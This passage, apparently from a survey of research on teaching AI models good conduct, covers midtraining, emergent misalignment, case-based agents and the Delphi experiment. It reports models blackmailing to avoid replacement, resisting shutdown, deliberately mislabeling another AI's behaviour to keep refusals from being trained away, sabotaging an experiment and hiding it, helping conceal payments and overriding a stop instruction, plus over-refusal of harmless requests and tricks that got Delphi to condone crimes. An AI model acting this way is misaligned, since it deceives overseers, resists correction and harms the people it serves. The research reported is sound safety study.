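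They therefore trained models on new text before the conversational training. Some of it was blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and some was stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with only generic conversational training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above.

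Many of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. About 12,000 of them narrated the thoughts of a character who coped well with pressure, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Models trained on both these stories and the documents misbehaved 1.3 to 3 times less often than models trained on the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

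The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the models still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character they had learned about.

A small change to the reinforcement learning itself also helped. Most of the safety exercises were harmful requests with few or no other instructions. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions but left the user's requests unchanged. Misconduct in the tests then fell somewhat faster, although the tools were never useful. This may be because a model trained only on harmful requests without tools can do well in training by being careful only when it has no tools. Lin and colleagues saw a similar benefit from varying the instructions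 in the card game.

Reinforcement learning can also spread good conduct to new situations without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training scenarios didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when users tried to undo it.

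### Different values from the same examples

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with preferences about cheese. A model spec is a document like Anthropic's constitution, and midtraining comes between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but gave affordability as the reason in one and a liking for American things in the other. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the pro-American copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

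The conversations about cheese fitted both sets of values, as Yudkowsky's argument about labels would lead us to expect, and the documents determined which set each copy learned. Similarly, if the office assistant's examples show it keeping records whenever a request looks odd, it might learn to protect evidence or merely to avoid trouble with the manager. Training it first on documents that explain the firm's reasons could make it more likely to learn the intended lesson.

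Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of replacement can distort judgement. Each fine-tuning example was an ordinary conversation with one question and one answer. In the tests, the model handled a company's email, found out that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
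|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But when Qwen3-32B had enough examples with written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents.

The researchers also compared ways of writing a spec. They started from five bare rules and either explained the values behind each rule or divided it into many narrower rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

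### How easily other examples override the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, in which a model had to assign crews to trading voyages for a fictional shipping office. The model's midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules or, in another version, dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

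When the two later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time.

The drop is understandable, because the other 98% of the examples didn't show whether the charter or the price should decide, and it is reasonable for a learner that treats its labels as correct to follow the 164 that did. Still, the result shows that a few direct examples can have more influence than a large set of documents. At the office, a handful of careless approvals could outweigh a long handbook if they were the only records in which the rules and convenience pointed to different decisions.

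Questioning the model would not have revealed the change. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter, and they favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the charter documents instead of unrelated text raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

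They also repeated the cheese experiment on six models and tested whether combining documents and examples had an effect beyond what each achieved alone. It did in about half of the twelve comparisons. When they repeated the misconduct experiment with Qwen2.5 and made 2% of the examples bad, the documents still reduced the model's misbehaviour from 65% of runs to 31%. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

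OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a more negative result. It followed up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved models' answers to questions about how an AI should act. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. They then trained both models, and a third that had seen neither set, on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

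The two sets of documents led the models to give different answers to multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, but the differences mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks. Even the model trained on stories of bad behaviour did at least as well in conversation as the model trained on neither set.

Several differences might explain why Anthropic's researchers had more success. The documents in the OpenAI experiment described AIs in fictional situations, not the principles that the model was supposed to follow. The later training also contained no examples of good conduct for the documents to explain. Neither company varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

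### An irrelevant sentence that helped

Large experiments like Anthropic's are expensive to vary, so de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the value of reasons on small models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They started with a behaviour that is easy to count. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150 simple maths problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical problems, and counted how often it boxed its answers. In some versions, every training answer began with the same extra sentence.

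| Sentence at the start of each training answer | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| This is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |
| The model always puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The sentence about boxing had the largest effect. The model seems to learn to write the sentence and then do what it has just written. The behaviour carried over just as well, in 97.4% of cases, when the researchers did not train the model on the boxed answers themselves. It also carried over when the sentence appeared at different points in the answer.

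The irrelevant sentences are harder to explain. The most effective one produced a gain of 52 percentage points, compared with 84 for the boxing sentence. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that it may prompt the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that a fixed opening makes a question about gifts look more like the maths problems from training. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

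The boxing sentence is also a weak example of a reason, because it states that the model always boxes its answers without explaining why anyone would want this. It may help mainly through the word "always", which shows that the rule isn't limited to maths. If so, stating how widely the rule applies may be enough, without a justification.

The researchers' examples about animal welfare came closer to giving real reasons. In one, a user asks whether to kill a harmless spider. Some training answers recommended moving it outside because it might be able to suffer, and others recommended the same thing to avoid a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons later expressed more concern for animals. But the test scored expressed concern, so a model could score higher by learning to mention suffering, even if its recommendations were the same.

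In a similar comparison, answers that explained why the model should keep running produced the strongest resistance to shutdown. The comparison answers also gave reasons, since they kept many of the practical arguments against shutdown.

These results weaken the claim that models generalise from the reasons in their examples. Examples that state reasons have repeatedly carried over better than examples that show only the right action. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test answers padded with irrelevant text, so part of their improvement from 15% to 3% could have another cause. The boxing result can't easily explain the success of the advice conversations, which had no opening sentence in common and hardly resembled the tests. They shared values with the tests, but also a careful tone and a consistent character, any of which might have carried over. A better experiment would keep the actions,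 length and style fixed and compare good reasons with bad or irrelevant ones.

### Later training that erases good conduct

A behaviour that carries over to new settings can still disappear when training continues. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released, using harmless examples unrelated to conduct. One model had originally learned from examples alone and the other from documents followed by examples. At the worst point, the examples-only model had lost 88% of its improvement and the other had lost 39%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

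The order of training also mattered. Fine-tuning on good conduct had lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions from about 70% to 48%, apparently because another model had written the examples. When, from the start of training, the researchers mixed in about 3,000 harmless answers that the model had written itself, the score returned to about 69% and misconduct stayed at 4%. In an earlier run that added such answers only afterwards, the score also recovered, but misconduct rose to 41%, close to its level before any training on conduct.

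This need not conflict with the lasting benefit at Anthropic, because the reinforcement learning there rewarded harmless behaviour, while the later examples here had nothing to do with harmlessness. A firm that retrains its assistant on routine invoices should therefore retest how the assistant handles deletion requests, even though none of the invoices involves deleting anything.

### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

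Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly.

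How often a model trained on flawed code gives bad answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found bad answers in 20% of samples for eight selected questions but 6% for a set of 48. When they trained a model on almost the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The difference therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the purpose of the person or system writing the code.

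One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, or personas, and the examples strengthen a bad one. Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. Give the model the same text twice, once with a description of the speaker as reckless and once with a description of the speaker as cautious.
2. Find the part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two.
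3. Remove that part throughout fine-tuning on bad examples.

Removing the reckless pattern reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model with no bad training produced harmful answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in this model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Nadaf also did not reproduce the effect of the security course. The models trained on code for teaching gave harmful answers at least as often as those trained on unexplained flaws, although both rates were low.

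Another explanation is that training tends to arrive at the more general rule, even when a narrower one also matches the labels. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting that "behave badly in general" is a more stable solution than "write flawed code but otherwise behave well" and fits the examples with a lower loss.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises persona explanations for relying on complicated manipulations of a model's internal activity. It asks whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given which situations the original model already represents as similar. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this approach. It found that the damage was uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear. On this view,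 emergent misalignment resembles label spreading, with the model's representations as the similarity measure. The model may represent flawed code and violent advice as similar even if an engineer thinks they have little in common.

Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, partly because researchers have tested different explanations on different models and data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets under the same conditions and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds had increased. An engineer who checks only the overall rate might therefore miss an increase in the behaviour that matters most for the job.

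If examples teach a model what kind of character would produce them, this could also explain why plain refusals had so little effect in Anthropic's experiment. We would expect almost any assistant to refuse blackmail, so a plain refusal gives little information about its character. A careful explanation gives more, and so does a hidden security flaw. Neither Nadaf nor Kutasov and colleagues tested this connection.

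### Failures that remained in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's newer models had stopped blackmailing people in the original simulations. Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures by placing models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. An automated auditor played the people and controlled the surroundings, and the researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found serious misconduct. They ran each scenario about 20 times per model. Because they had adjusted the scenarios using only some of the models, the rates of misconduct can't be used to rank the models fairly.

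The agents failed in four ways. Some interfered with an experiment they objected to, and one model often hid what it had done. Some helped a company founder conceal a payment from investors. Some gave false labels to another model's behaviour, and some encouraged an employee to disclose confidential information. Several of these cases involved Claude models with the newer training, so their good results in the blackmail tests had not carried over to every kind of office dilemma.

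The researchers also tested whether Claude Mythos Preview would label examples correctly when told how the labels would be used in training. They asked it to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "not compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals away, the model gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt said that the opposite label would have this effect, the model was wrong in 16.7% of cases. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model more often declined to give a label.

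The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, and models from other developers gave far fewer false labels. Even so, a firm that uses a language model to label its assistant's decisions should check whether the labels change when the model is told how the labels will be used.

In the concealed-payment case, GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways. In some runs, it sent investors misleading figures and altered a record at the founder's request. In others, it discovered the deception and warned the investors from the founder's computer, although he had told it to stop. The office assistant would face a similar choice if it found that a colleague had overcharged a client. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance favour raising concerns or refusing to continue over taking drastic action alone.

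In many of the other cases, the agents gave ethical reasons for their misconduct, such as protecting another AI or preventing the public from being misled. Lynch and colleagues' results show that a model can apply a familiar moral concern in a new setting and still give it too much weight against honesty or the limits of its authority. The study did not compare training methods, so it doesn't show that teaching reasons caused these failures. Examples that explain only why a concern matters may not teach a model how to weigh it against others, so a firm would also need examples in which two good reasons conflict.

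## Experiments with agents and language models that consult past cases

Engineers can give a language model a store of past cases and have it read the relevant ones before each decision. This is a form of case-based reasoning, which AI researchers developed long before language models.

### The working cycle

Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described the usual cycle in 1994. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) lists its steps:

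1. Retrieve past cases similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse the solution from a similar case.
3. Revise that solution where the new problem calls for something different.
4. Retain the new problem and its solution as a case.

Suppose a client tells the office assistant that the firm has charged them twice. The assistant retrieves last spring's dispute, in which the firm refunded the client before investigating. The new charge is fifty times larger, so the assistant revises the plan and asks the manager before refunding. It then stores what it did. If this decision was a mistake and nobody notices, the assistant may repeat it in later disputes. Ian Watson's extended cycle adds steps for reviewing whether each new case is worth keeping and for adjusting the index and weights used to find cases.

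*Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models can help judge similarity between cases, adapt old solutions and acquire new cases. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) argues for adding a memory of past cases on the grounds that agents built on language models invent facts, lose track of earlier sessions and are hard to explain.

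*Memento* (2025) expresses the cycle in symbols. In situation sₜ, with stored cases Mₜ, the agent draws a case cₜ with probability μ(cₜ | sₜ, Mₜ). The language model reads the case and chooses action aₜ with probability p(aₜ | sₜ, cₜ), which covers both reuse and revision. The agent then adds the situation, the action and the resulting reward to its memory. Training changes the retrieval rule μ but not the language model. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, μ returns a case even when nothing in memory resembles the new situation, so the language model then has to recognise that the case is irrelevant.

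Cases can also influence a model through training. A model first answers with the cases in its prompt, and the engineer then trains a model on those answers with the cases removed from the prompt. The trained model then doesn't need cases retrieved for each decision.

### Building a store of cases

A new store has few cases, and many possible situations will have no close match in it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to fill the gaps before users run into them. They illustrated it with questions that people might ask an AI system about the law:

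1. The researchers collected 33 seed cases, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the dimensions that affect which kind of answer is appropriate.
3. GPT-4 wrote variations of a seed case along one dimension at a time.
4. Members of the public rate possible answers for appropriateness and risk of harm, and correct badly written cases.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should include. The experts wanted to know, for example, whether children play the games and what data the advertisers collect. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the case, one where the advertisers collect no data, one where they collect it separately, and one where they collect it and share it with the company. For each version, people rate five kinds of answer, including a refusal, general advice, specific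 advice and a follow-up question.

For the office assistant, an expert might name "pending legal dispute" as a dimension. The program would then write deletion requests with and without a dispute, and people would judge both. This covers the kind of detail that label spreading missed in the newsletter example, but only if an expert thinks of the dimension.

Feng and colleagues described a process and gave examples, but they didn't test whether an AI system makes better decisions with the finished repository. They also warned that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or people have no firm view of it.

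### Precedents compared with written guidelines

Chen and Zhang, who both worked on the repository project, tested whether precedents improve decisions about whether to remove Reddit comments and how toxic social media posts are. They recruited 95 people from three Reddit communities and two groups with different experiences of toxic content. The participants used either written guidelines or 15 retrieved cases to make their decisions, and a language model was tested separately in the same way. A decision counted as correct if it matched the recorded decision for that group.

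Precedents raised accuracy in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. In the fifth, the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, the difference was too small to be reliable. The precedents and the correct answers came from the same records, which gave precedents an advantage over guidelines written separately. The result therefore shows that past decisions contain information about a group's habits that its guidelines leave out, but not that those habits are good.

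In those four groups, precedents helped people only when they were binding, meaning that the cases a participant marked as precedents determined the decision. When participants could decide freely after reading the same cases, they did about as well as with the guidelines, possibly because their own preferences influenced their decisions. On AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions after reading cases were 20 points more accurate than decisions with guidelines.

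Chen and Zhang also estimated accuracy with fewer retrieved cases. It levelled off at three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten in a third. With very few cases, sometimes none of them had the right decision. Binding precedents are risky then, because a person who sees that every retrieved case is a poor guide can't overrule them.

### Detailed rules, cases or plain refusal

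OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested whether cases could replace most of the rules. They fine-tuned two open models with 8 billion parameters on the same 500 harmful requests, using one of three kinds of answer:

- reasoning and an answer based on detailed rules for that type of harm
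- reasoning and an answer based on brief rules and example cases
- the same short refusal every time, without reasons

The models' prompts contained no rules or cases during the tests. The table gives harm scores, which are higher when a model gives more useful answers to harmful requests. The two adversarial tests are attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

| Model and test | No added training | Detailed rules | Brief rules with cases | Plain refusal |
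|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary requests | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, first adversarial test | 38.4 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3, second adversarial test | 16.5 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Deepthought, ordinary requests | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Deepthought, first adversarial test | 69.3 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| Deepthought, second adversarial test | 40.3 | 28.9 | 24.6 | 5.0 |

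Cases beat detailed rules in all six comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Plain refusal beat both in five of the six. The exception was Llama 3 in the first adversarial test, where cases did best.

Jin and colleagues report that plain refusal achieved this but led the models to turn down harmless requests indiscriminately, and that detailed rules reduced helpfulness more than cases did. They tested the models on safe requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. After training with cases, refusals of these requests rose from 12.0% to 14.8% for Llama 3 and from 11.2% to 13.4% for Deepthought.

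The next experiment replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, earned nothing for a bare refusal and earned a point for a refusal with reasoning. A further penalty kept it close to the original model. Llama 3 refused 10.9% of safe requests and Deepthought refused 8.8%, both below their original rates. In the first adversarial test, Llama 3 complied with 20.4% of requests, compared with 30.5% after fine-tuning with cases.

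These results don't isolate the effect of cases. The version with cases also had much shorter rules, and Jin and colleagues didn't test the short rules alone or try the reinforcement learning with detailed rules. Part of the benefit could therefore have come from the shorter rules or the training method.

Putting the rules or cases in the prompt, without further training, had mixed effects. In the first adversarial test, Deepthought's harm score fell from 69.3 to 41.2 with detailed rules and to 38.5 with cases. Llama 3 was safer without either, as its score rose from 38.4 to 63.8 with rules and to 58.2 with cases. The researchers suggest that long rules focus a model on the listed types of harm and make it more likely to miss others. An unlisted type of harm is a problem for rules in the same way that a situation with no close match is a problem for cases. Both models had lower harm scores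 with cases than with rules, but cases didn't reliably make up for a weak model's poor judgement.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

An agent can add to its own store of cases after each task. It often saves a lesson as well as, or instead of, a full record. Caputo describes a similar distinction in law between the facts of a case and its holding, the rule that later courts apply. A lesson is shorter than a record and easier to apply to other tasks, but the agent may draw the wrong lesson.

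In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) had an agent divide its experience into four kinds of memory: stable facts about the field, rules drawn from failures, templates for successful procedures, and an ordering of cases from easy to hard. The six test tasks required plans and diagnoses for technical work, such as stopping a research assistant from calling the same tool in a loop. On each task, the agent with these memories scored 4.0 and succeeded in all 15 trials. The best alternative scored between 1.3 and 3.8.

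The researchers then gave the memories to a new agent, which also scored 4.0 on all six tasks. On two tasks chosen to test this transfer, removing any one kind of memory lowered the score to between 3.0 and 3.4. Removing the facts lowered it the most.

This shows that one agent can use another's written experience on the same kinds of task, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks because the memories came from the same six kinds of project. The scoring also checked whether an answer mentioned particular safeguards, which the stored rules may have listed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that transfer may be limited when tasks are only partly similar and have different constraints.

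### When a lesson records bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a chance failure can produce a harmful lesson. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent could use either of two tools for a recurring job such as sending invoices. In the log, the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. One more failure should hardly affect the choice, since it would lower the success rate of a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

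The experiment had three steps:

1. A scripted agent used the better tool, and the researcher assigned the run a success or a chance failure.
2. A language model read the run and wrote a lesson.
3. A new session of the same model read the full log, the last result and one saved note, then chose a tool for the next run.

The table gives the average results for 11 models after a chance failure of the better tool.

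| Saved note | Model chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| Lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, but the writer was told to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| The same, but with one writing instruction for all outcomes and the option of recommending no change | 3.1% |

The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, yet it often outweighed hundreds of recorded runs. It had almost no effect when the model read it after a success, so the damage came from the lesson and the recent failure together. Lucky successes with the worse tool did little harm. The standard writing instruction may explain part of this difference, because it called for recovery procedures after a failure, which encourages the writer to recommend a change.

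Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a failure. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the situations where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and about 18 points in the other half. Some choices of the worse tool in that other half were not clear mistakes, because it could have been reasonable to suspect that the better tool had developed a fault.

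This is the same bias that Aiyer and colleagues found in people, but here the agent saves the biased lesson. Suppose the office assistant asks the manager before deleting some records, and the delay annoys a client. If it saves the lesson "don't wait for the manager", it may later act on that lesson at a firm facing a lawsuit. Nakayashiki's models could check their lessons against a long log of the same job. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have only one or two similar cases, so a bad lesson could well have more influence there. The study didn't test this, and each model made only one choice with one saved note.

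### Learning from one example at a time

One person teaching an agent can't supply thousands of cases. In *Stop replacing salt with sugar!*, Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learns ingredient substitutions one at a time, such as replacing butter with oil in a particular recipe. The agent describes each request mainly by the ingredient to replace, with a small weight on the rest of the recipe. For each possible substitute, it adds up the descriptions of the requests for which the teacher chose that substitute. It then ranks the substitutes by how well these totals match a new request.

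The agent has no exact match for an ingredient that the teacher has never replaced, so the researchers gave it a hierarchy of foods, in which salt and sea salt share several categories. The table shows how often the agent's first ten suggestions included the correct substitute when the examples came in random order.

| Examples | Counting past substitutions | Similarity without the hierarchy | Similarity with the hierarchy |
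|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 40.1% | 41.8% | 45.5% |
| All (about 49,000) | 50.3% | 51.3% | 52.1% |

The hierarchy made the largest proportional difference when the agent had few examples, and almost none when it had seen them all. The agent did worse when it used a language model's representations of ingredients instead, reaching only 13.5% with all the examples. Shared categories can also mislead an agent. Wheat flour and almond flour are both flours, but treating them as alike could endanger someone with a nut allergy.

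The order of the examples also mattered. When the researchers used an order that balanced common substitutions with new ones, the agent's first ten suggestions included the correct substitute 20.8% of the time after 100 examples. Its first suggestion was correct 11.0% of the time at that point, compared with 18.9% after all the examples. A real teacher would find this order hard to reproduce, because the program calculated it from the full set of examples.

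The examples came from comments on a recipe website and no individual user took part, so the agent learned the habits of many cooks rather than one person's taste. It also skipped the revision step, so it could name a substitute but couldn't adjust the quantity or the rest of the recipe.

### An application with no stored cases

In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance remains when the store has no cases from the relevant application. Many software agents ask a large language model to shortlist tools for each task. Levy and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to do this, using records of the agent's successful runs. The classifier doesn't retrieve past runs when it decides, but it learned about the agent's choices only from those records.

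The classifier's score is the share of needed tools that it ranked at the top. If a task needs three tools and two of them are among the classifier's first three choices, the score is 0.67. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 23% of test tasks needed a combination of tools that no single training run had included. The classifier scored 0.63 on these tasks and 0.81 on the others. For an application with no recorded runs, it scored 0.38.

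That is far better than chance, and better than a standard text search that hadn't been trained on the task. The classifier had learned some general signs that a tool is useful, such as a description that resembles the task, and these carried over to the new application, though what it had learned about particular tools did not. Performance improved with more recorded runs: in AppWorld as a whole, the classifier reached half of its full performance with 8 runs and 90% with 118.

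The classifier takes about 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7.5 seconds for the language model it replaced. In a live test on 24 tasks, the agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with the classifier and 29.2% with the language model, a difference well within the margin of error. Levy and colleagues recommend returning doubtful decisions to the language model. Given a randomly chosen correct decision and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the classifier is more confident in the correct one about 88% of the time.

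The researchers also expanded the store with reworded copies of recorded runs. This helped in most of the AppWorld applications but lowered the score for Spotify from 0.70 to 0.61. A reworded copy keeps the original label, so it can't teach a decision missing from the records. Feng and colleagues instead generated variations that change a relevant fact, and asked people for a new judgement on each. This can add decisions that the store lacks, but a person has to make each one.

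## Studies of the human judgements used as labels

A system trained on people's judgements can't learn from them how to settle questions those people disagree on, or how to notice things they miss. Delphi, an early attempt to teach a machine everyday morality from examples, had both problems.

### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi replied with a short verdict, such as "it's good". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and in a later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

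The Commonsense Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgements from four existing collections. Most came from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb about everyday life. The other collections contained short moral stories, offensive social media posts and clear-cut moral situations. A program turned this material into questions and answers. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement to accept, and the same sentence with "rude" instead of "kind" into a statement to reject. It also combined actions with different contexts, so fewer than 1.7 million of the judgements are independent. The people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white Americans doing paid tasks online.

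The researchers then fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters on the bank. They chose one already trained to answer commonsense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on facts. For example, judging that a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowledge of electric shocks.

Delphi's verdicts matched people's on 92.8% of held-out situations from the bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. When trained on only 0.1% of the training data, Delphi still scored 86.9% on an automatic test, compared with 93.2% when trained on the full set. Its verdicts also changed with context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong.

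### What visitors found

The public asked Delphi more than four million questions. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reports that users could get answers condoning crimes, including murder, by adding "if I really want to". Adding "without apologizing" to harmless acts, such as sitting in a chair, produced answers that they were rude. According to IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained To Offer Moral Advice*, Delphi's answer to whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy was "you should". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website had a disclaimer within days, and that soon afterwards visitors had to accept a set of terms.

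The 92.8% accuracy did not reveal this because the held-out situations came from the same collections as the training data. Many visitors tried to trick the program by adding conditions that few of the original labellers would have thought of. The setting had changed, but the right answer was not in dispute, since nearly everyone condemns genocide whatever its purpose.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people of low social or economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may have reflected how the world is rather than how people think it ought to be. Delphi also classified eating with the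 left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it offensive. Adding more American labellers would probably not have corrected this error.

The researchers collected new labels on about 78,000 of the visitors' questions and retrained the model, which reduced the error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, they combined Delphi's verdicts with explicit principles such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy on hostile questions by 3.7 percentage points and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0 points.

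Delphi's developers concluded that a system needs both examples and principles. They took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought ethical theory should both learn from people's judgements and use general principles to correct them. They also wrote that Delphi was not ready to be an authority on people's everyday decisions.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi gave the same sort of verdict on cheating a friend as on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a medical matter. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately included social conventions, citing psychologists who see no clear boundary between convention and morality. This defence is reasonable for a program that predicts what people will say, but weaker for an agent that has to act, because a dangerous act calls for more caution than a rude one.

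### From ETHICS to present models

One of Delphi's sources was the ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They collected more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, excluding moral dilemmas and discarding examples on which labellers disagreed. For longer scenarios, they used Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

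The benchmark has an ordinary test and a hard one. A program removed many questions from the hard test that a model could answer from superficial cues. The table shows average scores. On some tasks, a model had to get a whole group of related questions right.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% |
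| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0% | 47.9% |

On the hard test, BERT-base did no better than guessing, so its ordinary score was a poor guide to its grasp of morality.

Models have since improved greatly. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS questions that required moral judgement and had three people answer each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which are no longer the newest models, matched the majority answer 88% to 89% of the time. Any two people agreed 88% of the time, which implies that about 18% of the questions split the three people two to one. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be answers that one of the three people gave too.

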